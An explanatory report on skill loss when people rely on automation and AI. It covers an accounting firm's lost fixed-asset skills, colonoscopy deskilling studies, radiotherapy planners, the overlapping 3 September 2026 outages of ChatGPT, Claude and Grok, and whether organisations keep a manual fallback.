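The case is good evidence that an office can lose an essential skill while its software works perfectly. It does not show how often this happens, since Rinta-Kahila and colleagues noticed AccComp only because its accountants were struggling. They would probably not have noticed a firm that dropped similar software without trouble. They suggest comparing firms that kept the same software with similar firms that gave it up. The researchers have since discussed their explanation with four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but those four had read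 a summary of it beforehand, and their agreement does not show that the same thing had happened at their own firms.

### How reliance feeds on itself

The 2023 paper explains the loss as a set of feedback loops. When a job is difficult and tedious, people can make it easier by paying attention and getting better at it, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. A side effect of handing it over is that people stop worrying about the job.

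At AccComp this complacency weakened three habits. The accountants became less aware of the work they were doing. The software could show how it had arrived at a figure, but they rarely looked. They stopped keeping their knowledge up to date, and Amy often paid little attention during internal training because the software would apply the new rules anyway. They also stopped checking the results. When the tax office queried a report, their colleague Mary pasted the software's suggested answer into her reply. As their skill declined, they found the job harder to do by hand, so they relied on the software even more.

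Managers were caught in a similar loop. The software freed staff for other tasks and the firm became more productive, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. They encouraged the other accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and they never assessed the accountants' fixed-asset skills. With less pressure to keep up, the accountants became less attentive.

Features meant to keep people informed could also make them more reliant on automation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the software's explanations had this effect, because the accountants knew they could look something up if they needed to. A firm that buys an AI tool with an "explain" button should find out whether its staff use the button.

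The loops fit what the accountants described, but they show only the direction of each effect, not its size, so they cannot establish which remedy would have worked best. People may also lose skill without being complacent. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who delegates more work whenever the results with AI look better than their own. Delegating erodes the person's skill, which makes the results with AI look even better by comparison, and the person can end up performing worse than if they had never used it. A more capable AI can make delegation look beneficial for longer while increasing the risk of this outcome.

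If that is how it works, telling staff to stay alert is unlikely to be enough, since each step is a sensible response to the results they see. Changing the work itself is more promising. Using a related model, *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that keeping some practice within AI-assisted work weakens the loop, and that the trap disappears if people retain enough skill.

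### Why nobody noticed

People usually discover that a colleague lacks a skill when the colleague makes mistakes, but at AccComp the software prevented the mistakes. Athow (2025), in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*, quotes Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, calling the software "too perfect". Singh and colleagues similarly assume that people build skill best alongside a system that mostly works but occasionally fails.

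Managers were no more able to see the problem. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that managers in this position read the figures correctly, because every figure they receive really is good. Wage savings look the same whether or not the firm is still training people who could replace its experts, and no account records the loss of skill as a cost.

Workers sometimes notice the loss, though. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 cancer-care staff for a year at hospitals that had adopted an AI system for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15 percent faster, but within months some specialists said that their intuition was "rusting" and that they approved plans too quickly. The study recorded these worries as they arose, which the accounting study could not do, but it relied on what staff said and did not test how well they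 worked without the AI. AccComp's accountants remembered no such worries. Perhaps the cancer specialists noticed because they still had to judge each plan, while the accountants had little left to do except enter data.

Throughout this time the accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, even though the software did the work. According to the 2018 paper, misconduct in tax reporting can bring a company a higher tax bill and, in extreme cases, send an accountant to prison. But penalties follow errors, and for seven years there were hardly any, so the threat of penalties did little to keep the accountants careful. After the switch-off, Carol, the head of the unit, asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant replied that they came from the old software's report.

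### Was the software still worth having?

In the 2018 paper, the accounting manager is frustrated that the firm dropped the software without an equivalent replacement, and says profit margins in outsourced accounting are too thin for so much manual work. He also calls the experience a good "return to the roots" because his team had to understand the subject again. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the manager still considers the software highly beneficial and believes complacency caught his team off guard.

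He has a good case, because the software saved time and reduced errors for years, and the trouble began only when the firm removed it. But the researchers do not compare the hours it saved with the cost of the consultants, the training and two years of slow work. Blaming complacency also understates the firm's responsibility, since managers had entrusted the knowledge to one person and approved a replacement without knowing what the old software did. AccComp could have kept both the software and the skill by having its accountants do some of the work by hand. It later took a step towards this by automating some of the repetitive steps in the new system while expecting each team to know how to do the job.

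### What would have revealed the problem

Carol's question would have worked, and it takes a minute to ask. Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, made a similar suggestion to Athow: regular audits in which staff have to justify the results they pass on. Asking the accountants whether they were worried would not have helped, because they were not, and checking their reports for errors would have tested only the software.

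A trial run before the switch-off would have been the most revealing check. AccComp could have asked its accountants to prepare a complicated client's year-end figures in Excel, without the key user, and then compared them with the software's report. The difference in totals would have led the firm to the missing allocations, which nobody knew to look for. The trial would have needed to include rare events, such as scrapping a machine, because people are likely to forget tasks they seldom do. The firm had no other reliable figures to compare with, so once the software was gone, the accountants had to wait for clients and the tax office to find their mistakes.

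## Doctors working without AI after getting used to it

A Polish study suggests that doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel may get worse results without it within months, even though, unlike the Finnish accountants, they still carry out the whole examination themselves. Later studies have not found the same decline.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The doctors who do this, known as endoscopists, look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The usual measure of how well they look is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

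$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\text{examinations that find at least one adenoma}}{\text{all examinations}}$$

Endoscopists with higher adenoma detection rates prevent more bowel cancer. But the rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people. A doctor's rate can therefore fall when the mix of patients changes, even if the doctor is as skilled as before.

The AI analyses the camera's video during the examination and marks possible polyps, including adenomas, on the screen. It can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to clean the bowel wall and look behind its folds. A pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials found that the AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

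### What the Polish clinics recorded

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial in which the AI was automatically on for some days and off for others, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the AI.

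The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. They carried out 1,443 examinations without AI, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. The share of these examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). In the 734 examinations with AI during the later period, the detection rate was 25.3 percent.

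A fall of 6 points means doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062). They also found eight cancers, compared with six before. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique finds some reassurance in this, because cancers and large polyps are easier to see than small growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

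The decline was very uneven. Most doctors got worse, but four improved. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. At the clinic with the best starting rate, it fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent. At the other three clinics combined, the fall calculated from the study's counts was 4.5 percentage points, and the interval for the change (−9.5 to 0.6) just includes zero. Leaving out the worst result is bound to make the fall look smaller, but the calculation shows that much of the evidence for a decline comes from one clinic.

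The clinics with the highest rates had the largest falls, and Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Regression to the mean could also explain this pattern, since a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It would not explain why the average of all four clinics fell.

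### Patients, workload and other explanations

The study did not randomize doctors or patients between the two periods, and it had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so other changes between the periods could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the later figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic.

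Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the busier schedule could have left doctors tired or short of time. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the clinics had no recorded reason for 37 percent of the examinations.

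Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern. She adds that the study does not make clear whether the trial had randomized all the later patients examined without AI. The study also has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. If they were hurrying through a longer list of patients, they would have had less time to spot adenomas, and any resulting drop in detection would not be due to the AI.

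In a separate randomized trial, the same AI system raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, the AI should have raised the original rate of 28.4 percent to about 34 percent. The actual rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 percent, much closer to the roughly 27 percent that a 20 percent improvement on the later unaided rate would give. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on all days, including those when the AI was on. The cause could be a change in patients or workload, or doctors becoming less thorough about showing the camera the whole bowel wall. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

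Some evidence from Canada counts against tiredness as the cause in Poland. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's daily schedule. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4 percent of their first three examinations of the day and 40.9 percent of later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9 percent in the first three to 39.9 percent in later ones, possibly because doctors grew tired of the alerts. But the study only compared examinations within a day, so it does not rule out several months of heavier work as the cause in Poland.

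Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons other than using AI. This is a good answer to the suggestion that their skill was already drifting, but it does not rule out a sudden change in patients or workload. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, told the Science Media Centre that the study covered only one AI system. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that the system's benefits are typical of such tools and that people generally tend to over-rely on them.

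Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. One letter, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. Even a comparison with Polish clinics that had no AI that winter would help, since the suspension of screening presumably affected them too.

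If the decline is real, it also affects how researchers should interpret trials of AI. Many trials compare examinations with and without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the group without it may do worse than they once did because they are used to having it. The AI would then look more useful than it is. Zhou responds that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

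### Later studies in Norway, Japan and Poland

A Norwegian trial came closer to a real case of manual reversion, because the doctors stopped using the AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a finding doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory result.

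| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish and Norwegian rates measure different things, so only the changes within each row are comparable. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with no loss but also with a fall of about 5 points. Three of the six doctors did worse in the last phase and three did better.

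The Norwegian trial might have missed a decline like the one in Poland for two reasons. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may have paid it little attention and had no reason to rely on it. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the missed adenomas in Poland were mostly small, as the steady number of advanced ones suggests, a similar loss in Norway would hardly have shown up.

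The less experienced doctors did better with AI but did not clearly keep the improvement. Their rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, but once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio was only 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors had also gained more than a year's experience since the first phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

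*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors used it for some patients and not for others, much as in Poland. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors' results with a running total that rises when detection is better than expected and falls when it is worse. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25 percent improved, while the others showed no significant change.

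This is evidence against a lasting decline, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Gains from experience could cancel out a loss from using AI. The Polish study covered only about six months, so it has less of this problem but cannot show whether the decline lasted.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, tested whether learning with AI leaves newcomers less capable. They compared six doctors after initial training, some of whom had trained with AI and some without. Across 6,000 patients, the detection rate was 5.3 points higher among those who had trained with AI (2.9 to 7.6). These doctors also took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera, so they may have learned to look more carefully. The result gives no sign that training with AI kept doctors from acquiring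 the skill, but with only six doctors, the difference could easily be due to who was in each group.

### Lost skill or changed attention

Even if AI caused the Polish decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might still have been able to recognize an adenoma as well as before but searched less carefully. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

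If using AI made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, a change in how they searched is a more plausible explanation than a lack of practice. They did 47 percent of the later examinations in the study without AI, a total of 648 in about three months, which is not many fewer than the 795 in the period before. Airline pilots may go years without navigating by radio beacon, but these doctors kept looking for adenomas unaided throughout the study.

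An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which several of the critics cite, shows how such a change might begin. People watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Two gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, suggested in another letter to the journal that doctors may start waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. But nobody has shown that people's eyes keep moving less after the AI is switched off, which would have to happen for reduced eye movement to explain the Polish results.

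Van de Sande and colleagues describe a slower process they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their effort into something else. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps might concentrate on bringing more of the bowel into the camera's view. This could be a good use of the doctor's time as long as the AI works, but the hospital would need to make sure somebody could still spot polyps without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' results with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

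AI may also distract doctors with trivial growths. Henry and East (2026) suggested this in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, because doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and cancers without AI than with it. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for a doctor to need help finding them, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the matching had missed. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it, but the 31 and 16 cancers it reports would be 1.3 and 0.7 percent of the 2,356 patients in each group, which is a smaller gap. The team's explanation is at least as likely as distraction.

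How quickly doctors could recover depends on whether they have lost skill or changed how they search. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully could in principle start again the next morning, perhaps after a reminder or with a colleague watching the screen, but one who can no longer recognize a flat, pale adenoma needs practice and someone to point out the ones they miss. The Polish doctors could see that the AI was off, and evidently that was not enough to restore their earlier results. But they never worked without it for long, because it kept coming back on.

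The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a long time, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear over such a period, which would explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. Their figures don't show how long this takes, because an average over the whole final phase could hide a poor first week. Plotting the detection rate against the number of examinations since the AI was removed would help show how quickly doctors recover. That speed could suggest whether they had changed how they paid attention, which they could reverse quickly, or were relearning a skill, which would take longer.

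A clinic that plans to give up its AI could manage a week or two of weaker results by postponing less urgent patients or having two doctors watch the screen. The computer scientist Catherine Menon raised the danger of losing AI in a cyberattack with the Science Media Centre. A hospital would then have no time to prepare, and its doctors would also have to cope without their other systems.

### What radiotherapy planners said about themselves

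The cancer-care study by Ehsan and colleagues describes lost skill more directly but measures much less. Its 42 participants all came from a hospital group with five sites in North America. They were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. Dosimetrists work out how to aim radiation so that it destroys a tumour while sparing the organs around it. The AI produces a first plan for them to check and adjust.

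The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched people use the system in 52 sessions, asking them to think aloud. By the ninth month of routine use, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at making plans by hand. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the hospital took the system away. She was describing a lower manual throughput share, meaning that she could still make plans by hand, but not enough of them in a day.

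The researchers also asked two dosimetrists to make a plan without AI during a workshop. Both finished but took longer than they used to, according to the paper. The paper gives no times, and the researchers had not timed them on a similar case before they started using AI. A difficult case or an unfamiliar setting could also have slowed them down.

The sessions produced somewhat firmer evidence about habits. One dosimetrist who normally drafted three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. She said she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering". This shows that she was practicing less, which could weaken her skills, but not that they had already weakened.

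People's own accounts can exaggerate a loss of skill. The planners worried about becoming mere supervisors of the AI, and some wanted evidence of their value in case managers tried to cut staff. Spending several workshops discussing AI's effect on their skills may also have led them to blame it for ordinary bad days. Accounts can also understate a loss, since AccComp's accountants remembered no concern about their skills while they were using the software. Opinion surveys have the same weakness. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites one in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but those figures don't show how many have lost any.

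The colonoscopy studies measured performance, but their explanations of what the doctors were doing differently are guesses. The planners' accounts suggest that they may do worse because they accept the first plan that looks good enough, but give no reliable figure for the effect. A better study would measure performance and look for the cause. Before introducing the system, a hospital could have its dosimetrists plan ten old cases by hand, then repeat the exercise with equally difficult cases nine months later. It could record how long each plan took and have specialists score the plans without knowing when the dosimetrists had made them.

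The study also cannot show what a year with the AI alone would have done, because when staff began to worry, the researchers added a display of who had changed each plan and why. Some participants said that seeing how colleagues handled difficult cases sharpened their own manual skills. A few staff had found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly contest to predict its output. Nobody tested whether these staff planned better by hand than their colleagues.

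## AI model outages and whether adopters keep a manual fallback

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, and people in many jobs lost access to them for a few hours. An outage that short tests whether people can switch to another model, but not whether an organization could work without AI for weeks.

### Three AI services fail on one morning

OpenAI runs ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, Anthropic runs Claude and the coding tool Claude Code, and SpaceXAI runs Grok. All three companies log faults on public status pages. In the table, the start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the length of Grok's outage comes from eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The rest of the table comes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous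 outages* (2026).

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 | 34 min | A routing error |

The trouble began at about 9:23 a.m. New York time. Anthropic's fault affected Claude's website, its coding tool and its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log, lists seven affected models, from the newest to some much older ones. All but two had recovered by 15:25. OpenAI's routing error locked out only some users, but the company's log shows a later period of errors.

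Outages of a single AI service are common. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) considered an outage unusual only because three services went down at once. Claude had failed for about three hours on 24 August, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026).

None of the companies has confirmed a common cause. A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible, because they began within seven minutes of each other and Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI also apologized to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. However, SpaceX has other data centres, and Anthropic also uses computers at Amazon, Google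 and Microsoft, so the rental alone does not prove that the Memphis fault took down Claude.

ChatGPT failed 80 minutes later. ITPro relays a suggestion from social media that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Microsoft's email servers failed in a similar way that November. However, OpenAI blamed the ChatGPT outage on a routing error and has not said that extra traffic caused it.

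### Why a rival model was little help

Many organizations plan to switch to another company's model during an AI outage. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* ("Three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok"), writes that this did not work on 3 September because the three obvious choices were down at the same time.

The logged times suggest that the outages in Schoon's (2026) *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* overlapped for less time than the title implies. All three services had confirmed faults at once for 34 minutes, about a fifth of Claude's outage, plus any part of OpenAI's second period of errors that fell in the same hours. Google never reported an official Gemini outage, according to Schoon, though eWeek mentions complaints of slow and failed responses. A company that lost Claude could therefore probably have used another model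 for much of the morning, if it had prepared to.

Preparing for an outage is partly technical. Cornelißen explains that a team can switch providers in minutes if its software reads the provider's address from a settings file. If the team has to change the software and release a new version, switching may take half a day, which is longer than the Claude outage lasted.

The second model also has to be able to do the job. Commenting on an earlier Claude outage that June, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warns that different models produce different results, so a company has to keep testing its system with each one. For example, an insurer that has spent months adjusting its instructions so that Claude sorts claims correctly cannot assume that Gemini will sort them the same way. Thoughtworks suggests using the same model from a different host, which avoids that problem but leaves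 the company dependent on one developer.

A customer may also be unable to tell whether two suppliers are separate. One that kept Grok as a backup for Claude might have been relying on data centers in Memphis for both. A backup that works for one customer may also fail when everyone needs it at once. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 that computing power was scarce across the industry, so rivals might not have had the capacity to serve all of Claude's users.

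Cornelißen's preferred backup is a model that runs on the organization's own computers. It would be less capable, but he thinks it would be good enough for most everyday work. This is a sensible backup that would have worked throughout the outage, but it gives people no practice at working without AI.

Advice to users that day also focused on returning to automated tools. University of Iowa ITS, the university's computing department, told people to try again shortly or use alternative tools for critical tasks. It had seen no direct effect on campus users, so it had little reason to suggest more.

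### How people work when the model is gone

Thoughtworks writes that the June outage temporarily halted workflows around the world, and that engineers joked about having to "actually write code" again. These anecdotes don't show how many engineers stopped working, and those who carried on as normal had less to post about.

Outages can provide better evidence because nobody times them to suit users, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments and compare what people do during an outage with what they do at other times. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), the fall was larger for companies that had just released news and for those whose shareholders included more institutions that trade often.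 Share prices also moved in a way that suggested fewer well-informed trades.

Some investors apparently relied on ChatGPT to interpret the news and did not immediately read it themselves during outages, though they may have been able to. An investor who expects the service back within hours may wait, but would behave differently if it were gone for a month.

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, also used ChatGPT outages, but to test whether AI was the reason some hedge funds did better than others. Funds that had adopted it earned 3 to 5 percent more a year, adjusted for risk, than those that had not. Both studies concern finance, where researchers can see every trade. Similar records are harder to find for a law firm or a benefits office. Neither study measures how much work people complete by hand.

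Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 lasted four weeks, so it was closer to the withdrawal of a model than to a brief outage. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, tracked 36,000 people in Italy and other European countries who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the days after the ban, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better work. Experienced ones were largely unaffected, apart from small changes in routine tasks.

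*Beyond Code* (2025) examined the same ban over 16 weeks, with 88,022 developers, and found instead that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent, which implies that losing it would reduce output by about 6 percent. The first study's short window may explain part of the disagreement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that some Italians evaded the ban and that many developers may not have used ChatGPT before it, either of which would make the effect of losing access look smaller.

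The ban also came within months of ChatGPT's release. Few programmers had used it long enough to forget how to work without it, and it did far less of their work than current tools do. The 6 percent loss in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a similar ban today would do little harm.

More recently, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers (METR, 2026). Starting in August 2025, it had 57 of them list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The experiment went wrong because many programmers did not want to work without AI and refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks off their lists for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

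METR's results give a rough manual throughput share. Among the ten programmers who had been in an earlier study, AI cut the time per task by 18 percent. In the time they took to do 100 tasks with AI, they would have done about 82 without it, a share of 0.82 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.09). Among the new recruits, AI cut the time by only 4 percent, so the share was 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09).

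These shares are almost certainly too high, since the programmers held back the tasks on which AI helped most. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, a share of 0.1. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and AI tools have improved a lot since. But the study suggests that much of the difficulty was reluctance. These programmers had a median of ten years' experience and could generally do the work by hand. An employer could require them to do so in an emergency, but that would not work with newcomers who had never learned how.

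### A decline without an outage

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse for several weeks while it kept answering. Anthropic later traced the problem to three changes in the product. Nolan gives the dates:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Faster answers, but worse ones |
| 26 March | Introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session | Forgetful, erratic behaviour, and users reached their usage limits sooner |
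| 16 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools | Measurably worse code |

Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April, 47 days after the first change, and published its explanation three days later. None of the changes stopped the service, and the first made Claude Code respond faster, so a monitor that checks whether it responds would have raised no alarm.

Users noticed that something was wrong but had trouble working out what. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so their complaints did not match. A model that is working normally also gives some bad answers, so an engineer whose colleagues said the tool was fine might reasonably have blamed the task or their own instructions.

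According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that users were largely responsible. It later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit and had announced them in its public list of updates. The company denies that it lacked transparency. Customers who waited for Anthropic to declare a fault would have waited seven weeks.

The size of the decline is uncertain. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That is one company's measurement, and Nolan does not explain how it combined the three factors. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Those tests found only tiny differences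 between separate models, so they are not evidence that Claude Code had declined.

A reasonable check could also have missed the decline. The API was unaffected throughout, so a company that tested Claude through it every morning would have found nothing wrong, even as its engineers got worse results from Claude Code. The test has to use the same product the staff use. For example, a company could give Claude Code the same 40 programming tasks each week. If it normally solves 34 and one week solves 25, the company has a reason to stop using it for important work, even if the supplier's status page shows no problem. This would be an impact tolerance for quality, as Shelby proposes.

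Without such a test, the company depends on its engineers to recognize bad code. Kennedy warned that novices would miss the flaws and release them to customers. Engineers therefore need to be able to judge code unaided before manual reversion as well as during it, because a team that can't tell good code from bad won't know that it should revert.

Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Nolan thought the decline might push heavy users towards OpenAI's Codex. Her article does not mention any team that went back to writing code by hand.

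### Whether firms keep the procedures and the people

In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, only 12 percent of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Fifty-six percent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) similarly reports that enterprises say they are ready for AI agent failures but few test their recovery often.

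The 12 percent figure measures only the ability to stop the AI, and an organization could do that yet have nobody to take over the work. Some of the remaining 88 percent may also have a process for stopping it, but one that is untested or that the respondent had not heard of. Tamim Ahmed argues on ISACA's website that an organization needs to know who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how quickly, and that a written policy is weak evidence that it could do so under pressure.

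ISACA also asked respondents to the poll how people supervise AI. Thirty-six percent said humans approve most AI actions beforehand, 26 percent said they review a selection afterwards, 11 percent said they step in only when alerted to a problem, and 20 percent did not know. People who approve actions beforehand at least stay familiar with the work, but Bainbridge and the accounting case both suggest that checking a reliable system does not prepare people well to do its job themselves.

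The best evidence on staffing comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which covers 5,414 companies that together employ 38 percent of US programmers. All of them already paid for GitHub, which began selling an AI coding assistant called Copilot to large companies in January 2023.

Raymond and Dillon used the dates of companies' regular contract reviews with GitHub, rather than comparing companies that bought Copilot with those that did not, because the buyers were already hiring more. A big company finds it easier to buy a new product during a review, when its lawyers and security staff are already looking at the contract. The dates were fixed before Copilot existed, so they should be unrelated to hiring plans. A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting for theirs.

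Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers did not change. The companies did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not shrink in the first year. In checks on the result, the reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants or on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale.

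In the short term, companies are fairly well placed to revert to manual programming, because they still employ people who learned to program without AI. This will become harder if they hire fewer junior engineers. Suppose a company that used to hire 100 a year now hires 60, and they leave at the same rate as before. After ten years, it will have 40 percent fewer engineers from that decade's hiring than it would have had at the old rate, and those it has will have learned the job with AI. Many of today's experienced engineers will have moved on or retired by then.

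The study ends in June 2025 and covers an assistant that mostly suggested code and answered questions, so newer agents that write whole programs could have a larger or different kind of effect. People these companies turned away may also have found programming jobs elsewhere, in which case the skill still exists at another employer. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though the findings are not very favorable to Copilot.

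The monthly hiring rate fell even among companies that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic conditions rather than AI.

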